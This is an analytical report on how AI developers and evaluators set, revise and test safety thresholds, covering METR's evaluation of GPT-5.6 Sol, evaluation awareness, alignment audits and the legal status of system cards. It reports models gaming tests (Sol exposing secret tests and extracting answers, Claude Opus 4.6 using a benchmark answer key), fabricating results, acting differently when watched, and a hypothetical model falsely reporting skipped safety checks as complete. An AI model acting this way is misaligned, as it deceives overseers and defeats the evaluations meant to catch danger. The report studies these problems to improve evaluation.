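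Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy and called it minor. The entry in the version history describes the new wording but gives no reason for it, and refers readers to the policy's changelog. One legitimate reason could be that some employees need access to a model to work on it, and a company may not be able to promise that it can stop a determined expert among them. If so, Anthropic claimed too much in the old standard and is more honest in the new one.

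But that reason would have applied just as well a year earlier, and Anthropic made the change only when it was about to have to meet the standard. Versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both provide for cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that the company can't yet implement. Version 2.0, at least, requires approved interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If Anthropic could not protect Opus 4 against skilled insiders, it could have left the standard alone and reported the gap. Nothing public establishes that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but after changing the footnote, it no longer had to show whether it met that standard.

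### A threshold that Anthropic said it had reached

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been tested hardest, because the company's models approached it throughout 2026 while its wording kept changing. In version 3.0, the threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress, so the threshold is harder to reach under this reading than under the other. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview the same month.

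Anthropic described this as one of two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance of the policy. Zhu traced the whole revision and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five, but someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed two of them on the strict standard. A marked-up copy is therefore more useful than a long explanation, though it doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

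The July version defines doubling the rate of progress more exactly, as making as much progress in one year as one would otherwise make in two. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, the doubled pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18. The baseline is the fastest pace that AI developers had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic will also count the threshold as met if it expects such a doubling, provided that automated research is plausibly a major cause and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

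Anthropic concluded in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 that there had been no sustained doubling in the rate of progress. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the low end of that range is well short of a doubling, the estimate leaves open whether the threshold was crossed. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings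 that most informed METR's conclusions, which makes the estimate hard for others to check.

Five days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the prospectus, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the direction of the research. Still, someone who read only the card would have been more reassured than someone who read the prospectus.

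Anthropic declared the threshold crossed despite strong commercial reasons to find otherwise, which is the best evidence that a published threshold can hold. But by then, crossing it committed the company to less. Under the July policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop, but it plans security research, central logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports.

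At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen safety and security, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay counts against the fear among critics of version 3.0 that a company without a pledge will never pause. Still, a pledge lets outsiders know beforehand what will make a company stop, and object if it doesn't. They learned of this delay only when Amodei announced it. Anthropic is also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

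### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

Companies must be able to correct bad thresholds, so a change alone is not a sign of bad faith. Readers can check when the company changed the threshold, what reason it gave, whether the new threshold is stricter or looser, and whether the company still reports results against the old one.

Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, shortly before its uncertain June verdict on Claude Mythos 5. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a revision made on a random day has a one-in-three chance of falling in the two weeks before a release, so the timing is weaker grounds for suspicion than it looks. The date matters more when the company would soon have had to meet the standard it changed, as with the security footnote.

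A good reason for a change should explain its size and should have applied equally before the result came in. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. Being three days late could justify an extension of a few days, but not of three months. Anthropic's other reason was that hurried testers elicit less of a model's ability, which would justify a longer interval even if it had met the deadline. Its reason for revising the weapons threshold, "to better track the threat model of concern", is too general to check this way.

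Whether a change loosens or tightens a threshold is informative mainly when many changes are considered together. A single loosening may well be right, for example if the old threshold flagged a harmless skill. But if companies were only correcting mistakes, one would expect a fair number of changes to be tightenings, and in Zhu's data three-quarters were loosenings. Early frameworks may have promised too much, in which case honest corrections would also tend to loosen them. The direction of a change is also sometimes less clear than a summary suggests. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and disclosed this in its changelog. Under the old text, staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the change was smaller than the two labels suggest.

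Reporting results against the old threshold is the most useful safeguard, because it works even when readers distrust the company's reasons for the change. Suppose Model M's developer raises its threshold from 60% to 70% in April, explaining that the technicians used to set the old threshold were unusually weak. Model M then scores 65%. If the developer reports only "below our threshold" in the system card, readers can't tell that this is true only because the threshold was raised. If it reports "65%, below our threshold of 70% but above the 60% we used until March", a biologist who doubts the explanation can apply the old threshold.

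Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the company's former goals in their original wording, with the date Anthropic set each one. The archive shows, for instance, that Anthropic set a goal for its internal search for jailbreaks in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as complete on 6 October. The record is less helpful for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for regulators. Its changelog lists four versions and mentions revised thresholds for automated research and new weapons, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts by the time Zhu collected the documents, so nobody could compare the old thresholds with the new.

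## Which evaluations cannot be specified in advance

A company could not specify every evaluation in advance, even if it never changed its thresholds. Model M's developer could fix a pass mark of 106 because it knew what it was testing for, what counted as a right answer and roughly how hard the questions were. It also assumed that the model would behave in the test as it does elsewhere. At least one of these conditions often does not hold for frontier models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, attribute the difficulty to how developers make these models. Engineers design an aircraft's controls to a specification, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective and find out afterwards what it can do, so some of their testing is exploratory.

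### Searching for behaviour nobody has described

The AI Security Institute uses two kinds of red-teaming. In scenario-based probing, experts write down particular steps of a task, such as committing a crime, and then check whether a model will help with them. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. A team can register its scenarios almost word for word before testing. It can also register a goal, but not the route to it, because the testing is meant to find that route. Alignment audits, in which testers look for signs that a model deceives its users or works against its instructions, are even harder to specify in advance, since the testers may not know which behaviour they are looking for.

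The institute's own preregistrations cover the risk, the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation procedure and even the headline statements it expects to make. They leave out the final prompts, tools and settings, which evaluators can only tune once they have the model. The institute uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing so that this tuning doesn't inflate the scores.

The institute also plans for surprises by testing in tiers. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. If these find something concerning or unexpected, it moves to manual work and some expert red-teaming, then, if necessary, to several weeks of deeper study that can include trials with people. The institute can therefore specify in advance what would trigger the later tests, though not which ones it will run. But a reassuring first result triggers no further testing, so a poor automated test could end the inquiry.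 The institute lists such false negatives as an open question. One remedy would be to send a random share of the unsurprising results for deeper testing too.

Red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, according to the institute, so if the model does something dangerous, they know it can but not how often it would.

### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes testers know what they want to measure, but the model does something that the scoring rule handles badly. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in June, to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure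 it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, the longest of which takes a person about a day.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same software. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

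| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standing rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the usual pace of progress at one doubling every four months, so a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months. By the lowest value, Sol was roughly level with February's Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

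How a tester scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the longest tasks, of which six succeed honestly, six fail honestly and eight involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The curve therefore crosses 50% before these tasks, at them, or beyond them, where there are no tasks to check it against. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

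Before it tested Sol, METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure. The rule determined which of the three values was standard, so nobody could accuse METR of choosing 11.3 hours because it liked the result. It also kept the figure comparable with those for other models METR had scored the same way.

But no rule could establish whether Sol would have solved those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it never would have, counting them as successes assumes it always would have, and discarding them assumes it would have succeeded about as often as it did when it didn't cheat. That last assumption is doubtful if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck. A rule written in advance also can't list every trick. "Strategies disallowed by the task" is broad enough to cover a trick METR had never seen, but someone still has to decide whether an act qualifies, and cheating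 that nobody detects counts as success.

The standing rule also gives the lowest estimate, whereas a rule-out claim should err on the high side. In Model M's plan, refusals and crashes counted as correct answers for this reason. A developer could register a similar rule for cheating, under which it scores the runs both ways and claims that the model is below the threshold only if the higher score is below it too. With a threshold of 40 hours, the result for Sol would then have been "not ruled out". A plan could also require testers to repair the tasks and rerun them if the model cheats in more than a set share of runs. METR suspects that the prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might have made some of the data usable, though the repairs and reruns would have taken time before the release.

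Cheating in general was no surprise, since METR had detected and catalogued it in its evaluations a year before, as described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). By December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan was measuring it over 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers can thus plan for behavior that surprised them a year earlier, although a low rate on 25 scenarios is little evidence about tricks that no scenario covers yet.

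METR did not call any of its three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, since the Critical threshold requires far more than the ability to complete a day's programming. But the trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it, and detecting such a model is one of the main reasons to test.

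### Tests that models outgrow

METR had begun to run out of sufficiently hard tasks before Sol cheated on them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

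A tester may not be able to predict when a model will beat a test. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into, and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. These 12 successes support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. They put no upper limit on what it could do to a harder network, and the institute describes its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

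Zero Energy had also been uninformative while it was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which gave no warning that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, would solve every run that it finished. The institute recommends giving partial credit, or breaking a hard task into stages, so that testers can see how close a model is to solving it.

New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the price of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two specialists on each would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and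 METR's researchers judged none of them useful. METR can decide beforehand who will grade such work and on what scale, but it can't specify in advance which ideas will be good.

A developer can decide in advance what it will conclude if a test saturates, even without knowing when that will happen. Model M's developer could write that if the model solves more than 80% of the hardest items, the test no longer supports any claim that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic had only part of such a rule for its research tasks, because it called for closer scrutiny if a model passed them but didn't specify what kind.

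### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-scored test of the right difficulty can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that this happens. Claude Opus 4.6, working on a test of web research called BrowseComp, noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic also examined its models' internal workings and found signs that they represented the situation as an evaluation in about 26% of problems on a coding test and 16% on a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research.

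These percentages show that models recognise tests, not that they act differently as a result. Better evidence of a change in behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who had trained a model not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. When they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, it behaved covertly more often, and when they introduced such reasoning, it behaved covertly less often. So at least part of the measured improvement depended on the model's awareness of the test. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

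Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity they call the Evaluation Differential. If P_T is how often a model shows some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so on comparable tasks in ordinary use, then

ED = P_T − P_D.

To compare different behaviours, they divide the ED by the typical spread of the scores, √((σ_T² + σ_D²)/2), plus a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. They treat the plain difference as the main figure for safety decisions.

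They prove that an average score can't reveal this gap, however many runs go into it. For example, one model might always refuse dangerous requests when they look like a test and never refuse them in ordinary use, while another refuses half the time in both settings. On an equal mixture of both kinds of request, each model refuses 50% of the time, but the ED is 100 points for the first and zero for the second.

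A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, and how much this weakens a published claim depends on the kind of claim. A claim that a model can build a working exploit holds if the model has built one, whatever it believed about its situation. A claim about how often something happens is weaker, because the rate in real use may differ. A claim that a behaviour stays below a threshold is the weakest, because a model that behaves well when watched can make a false claim look true. For example, a developer might find that a model schemes in 5% of test scenarios and claim that it schemes in less than 10% of real use. That claim is false if testing lowers the rate of scheming by at least five percentage points.

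Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit, TRACE, which narrows such claims to what the evidence covers. The auditor writes down the exact claim, how to score the behaviour, which direction is safer and which version of the model is involved. The auditor then prepares each task in two forms, one resembling a test and the other ordinary use, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The same model does both versions of each task. The auditor removes possible clues that it is being tested, one at a time, to see which ones change its behaviour, then prints a restricted claim beside the original. For the OpenAI and Apollo result, the restricted claim is that training reduced covert behaviour in the reported tests, but that this doesn't establish a lasting reduction when the model is in ordinary use.

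The auditor has to set this threshold, like any other, before seeing the gap. Ordinary use is much harder to define in advance, because users do many different things and a developer working alone could choose a definition that resembles the test. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues classify claims based on them as undetermined.

The model may also recognise the replay as a test, even in ordinary-looking conditions. If the scheming model recognised half of the replayed tasks and behaved well on those, it would scheme in 15% of all the replayed tasks, and the auditor would measure a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied their method only to published reports and measured nothing new, so nobody knows yet how large these gaps usually are.

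### A plan for an open-ended audit

These obstacles leave a good deal that a team can settle before it starts. For an alignment audit of Model M, with the model doing paid work as an assistant that runs laboratory equipment, the team might lodge this plan:

| Decision | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Search effort | Eight auditors for 50 hours each, using the version planned for release and a version trained not to refuse |
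| Stopping rule | Stop after 400 hours, whatever they have found |
| Surprises | Two reviewers who don't know the scores classify any conduct that the plan doesn't cover. The team reports results with and without those runs, and claims nothing that depends on the choice. |
| Failure to discriminate | If the audit misses more than one of five faults that another team has planted in a copy of the model, finding nothing will not count as evidence of safety |
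| Labels | Call every finding exploratory, and state how many scenarios the auditors tried and how they chose them |

The rule for when to stop testing affects any estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of scenarios, and auditors stop as soon as they see it. If they see it in the 20th scenario, they might report a rate of one in 20. Averaged over many such audits, the reported rate would be about 4.7%, because audits that find the behaviour early report much higher rates. Stopping after a long run of scenarios without the behaviour biases the estimate downward.

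Planted faults help test an audit because nobody has a list of the real faults to check its findings against. If auditors find four out of five faults that somebody else planted, their report that they found nothing else is stronger evidence that there are no other faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them doesn't guarantee that the auditors would find natural ones.

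### From a surprise to a tested claim

Suppose the auditors once see Model M report an equipment safety check as complete when it has skipped the check. They write more scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and in the end they see it in nine out of 60. This is good evidence that the behaviour exists, but 15% is a poor estimate of how often it occurs, because the auditors looked for situations that would trigger it.

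They now write a claim that a result could refute: "In laboratory jobs where a check does not run, Model M reports it as complete less than 10% of the time." They freeze the claim, the scoring rule and the model version. A second team, which has not read the transcripts, writes 300 new scenarios from a description of the jobs. The claim passes if the behaviour appears in 19 or fewer of the 300, because 19 is the highest count for which the upper limit of an exact binomial interval is below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the claim would have less than a 2% chance of passing.

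The behaviour appears in 12 of the new scenarios, or 4%, with an interval from about 2% to 7%. The developer can publish the claim for simulated jobs and report the earlier result, nine out of 60 (15%), as exploratory. The fall from 15% to 4% doesn't mean the model improved. The multi-model study of food diaries and peer reviews also separated exploratory from confirmatory results, using the first new model as its confirmatory test.

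Fresh scenarios can still be too alike. If the second team wrote ten templates and 30 versions of each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.05, the 300 scenarios would carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. The upper limit would then rise to about 9%. A high enough correlation would push it past 10%, so the plan should specify the number of templates.

Model M may also have recognised that the jobs were simulated. Suppose the team replays 300 real jobs, with the customers' consent, and the model misreports the check in 36 (12%). The interval runs from about 9% to 16%, so the real rate might still be below 10%, but the developer no longer has grounds to say so. It can keep the claim about simulated jobs if it prints the result for real jobs next to it.

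### Why a danger needs less evidence than its absence

The auditors could have warned customers about the skipped checks as soon as they had confirmed one case, long before they knew the rate. Developers already publish some findings without a rate. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A reader can't tell from this whether to expect such behavior once in ten tasks or once in 10,000, but a laboratory has enough reason to check the model's work.

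One confirmed case proves that a behaviour exists, as Astra's exploits proved that it could hack, but a single clean run can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A confirmed case is equally strong evidence even if it took a wide search to find. Prevagen's maker could expect a favourable result from 30 comparisons by chance alone, but breaking into a hardened browser isn't a statistical fluke. A false warning also usually does less harm than a false reassurance.

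This lower standard has limits. A program that wrongly flags 1% of transcripts containing no misconduct will flag about ten out of 1,000 from a model that has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts or reproduce the behaviour before publication. False warnings also keep useful tools from people who need them, and a company may benefit from a reputation for alarmingly powerful models. A statement about a danger's frequency or severity needs the same support as any other claim.

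A critic could object that this arrangement gives developers a reason to test less. Suppose two companies have the same model, which does something dangerous in 1% of audit sessions. One company runs 30 sessions and has a 74% chance of finding nothing. The other runs 300 and has a 5% chance. If both publish what they find, the company that ran fewer sessions will usually look safer. Press coverage also discourages thorough testing. After METR and OpenAI disclosed Sol's behaviour, Transformer, The Decoder and R&D World used the word "cheats" in headlines.

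The objection is much weaker if companies can claim a behaviour is absent only as strongly as their search supports. After 30 sessions without the behaviour, a company can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 9.5%, not the 1% that red-teamers could claim after 300. A company that wants to call its model safe to release needs the lower limit, so it has to run more sessions. If those sessions reveal the behaviour, the company has to report it, but it also learns what to fix before its customers discover the problem.

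Well-informed readers may also give a developer credit for bad results. METR found the reports of Sol's cheating and concealment reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring, reasoning that a company that catches these faults would probably catch worse ones. It added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Almost any result could be excused this way unless METR says how it would tell whether a model behaves better or only hides its misconduct better, and METR acknowledges that this takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Planted faults would help here too, because if the monitoring still caught them while reports of natural misconduct fell, the fall would be evidence that the model was behaving better.

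A rule about claims still can't make a company investigate a subject. If a developer runs 30 sessions, or none, and leaves the subject out of its system card, it hasn't published an unsupported claim or broken a plan.

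## What the law requires of a system card, and who can check it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes that kind of silence harder for the largest developers. It applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

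### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The law's main provisions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. Smaller frontier developers have to give only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

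The provisions call for "summaries" and don't require developers to give the number of test items, the elicitation method, or the results that would have changed their conclusion. Model M's developer could probably comply with a paragraph saying that it had tested for help with biological weapons and found the model below its threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited".

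The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law could cover a claim that Model M doesn't help novices with a dangerous pathogen, but it probably wouldn't cover a claim about how often the model reports skipped safety checks as complete.

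The law doesn't require developers to fix their thresholds before testing. If they make a material change to their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That should make unannounced revisions like those Zhu counted somewhat harder. But a developer that raised its threshold the day before a release could write "below our threshold" in the card, and outsiders might not learn for four weeks which threshold it meant. Only the law's separate ban on misleading statements might prohibit this.

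### Good faith and prior evidence

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so a developer that was honest but careless can't rely on the exemption.

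Advertising law, with its demand for evidence before publication, is stricter in two situations:

| The claim in the card | Advertising law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| True, but the developer lacked adequate evidence when it published | Unlawful | Lawful, unless the wording misleads readers about the evidence |
| False, but honest and well supported | The FTC can still charge that the claim is false | Exempt |
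| False and honest, without adequate evidence | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, because the statement was not reasonable |
| False, and the developer knew it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The first row matters most for system cards. Under SB 53, Model M's developer would probably face no penalty for its unsupported sentence about novices if a later trial confirmed it. Because the law penalises unsupported claims only when they turn out to be false, a developer that expects to be right has less reason to pay for the trial.

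The second row is easier to defend. Testers sometimes find a better elicitation method months after a careful developer has ruled out an ability, and a fine would punish the developer for the limits of the science at the time. But the provisions don't define "reasonable under the circumstances". A court could decide that it means having the evidence experts would expect, and SB 53 would then treat false claims much as advertising law does. A court could also count a lack of time before release as one of the circumstances, which would make the exemption much broader.

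The exemption was a late concession to the bill's opponents. According to the committee, legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the law's revenue threshold for large companies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The California Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

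### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the law came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke its legal duty to follow its own framework.

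OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. On that reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

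OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification in the card for the model that the clarification excused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was explaining its original meaning or changing it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The whole defence also depends on a rule-out claim about autonomy, and the Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously.

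The good-faith exemption covers statements, so it could protect a sincere and reasonable claim by OpenAI to have followed the framework. It doesn't apply to the duty to comply with the framework, which is in a different subdivision. OpenAI could therefore have violated that duty even if it described its compliance honestly.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company chooses its own safety plan, may change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. Even so, the complaint would have had no legal force a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's framework was still a voluntary commitment.

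### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to pre-specification. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to define measurable tiers of risk in its framework and to explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also agrees to include a safety margin that accounts for the limits of its tests.

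For each model, the company then gives the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why it treats the risks as acceptable. The report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is the closest either regime comes to STREAM's request for falsification conditions, which none of the three spring 2025 cards met. Model M's developer might write that its conclusion would fail if a new tool let the model read photographs of failed cultures, or if another group's elicitation raised the model's score above 60%.

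A company can still revise its tiers, but it has to record how and why in a changelog. The criteria are therefore set before the report on a given model, but possibly after the company has seen that model's early scores. The public sees less than the AI Office does, since companies publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. It therefore has to trust that the AI Office reads the reports carefully. SB 53 gives the public a document but doesn't require any official to test its reasoning. The AI Act's fines for these developers are also larger than SB 53's, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

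### The suits and subpoenas of 2026

American officials have mostly turned to older consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and offered a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. The state alleges, for instance, that OpenAI squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into a week to release the model a day before a rival's. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

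In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The letter accuses OpenAI of assuming without checking that its test environment was sealed off (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition also demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents on the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which may later help investigators establish what the company knew and when.

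Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern children, medical advice and users in distress, but they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that the allegations don't by themselves establish that OpenAI is liable.

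On the same day, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of deceiving anyone.

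None of these actions is known to rest on a system card. Florida's factual allegations don't name one, though Florida does invoke OpenAI's safety framework and quote the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI published together with that model's system card. In the quoted passage, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida uses this warning as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. Press accounts of the eight later suits describe the allegation about safety testing in general terms. The FTC's request for marketing materials could cover system cards if the agency regards them as marketing.

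### Is a system card advertising?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a system card isn't advertising. A card runs to hundreds of technical pages, few customers read it, and much of it describes the product's faults. Since January, California has also required large developers to publish the core of it, and the companies could argue that obeying a disclosure law isn't advertising. They might also seek the protection granted in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), where a federal appeals court held that drawing disputed conclusions from honestly reported data in a scientific article wasn't false advertising.

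The arguments for treating system cards as commercial speech are stronger, at least for the claims that matter most. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the US Supreme Court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech, though they discussed public health. It relied on the combination of their advertising format, their reference to a product and the company's economic motive. A system card clearly refers to a product and arguably has an economic motive, since a bank or hospital may want to see one before it buys. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court went further and held that Nike's letters and press releases about conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, because a seller was making factual statements about its own business to likely buyers. A developer that writes "our safeguards are sufficient" in a system card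 is in much the same position.

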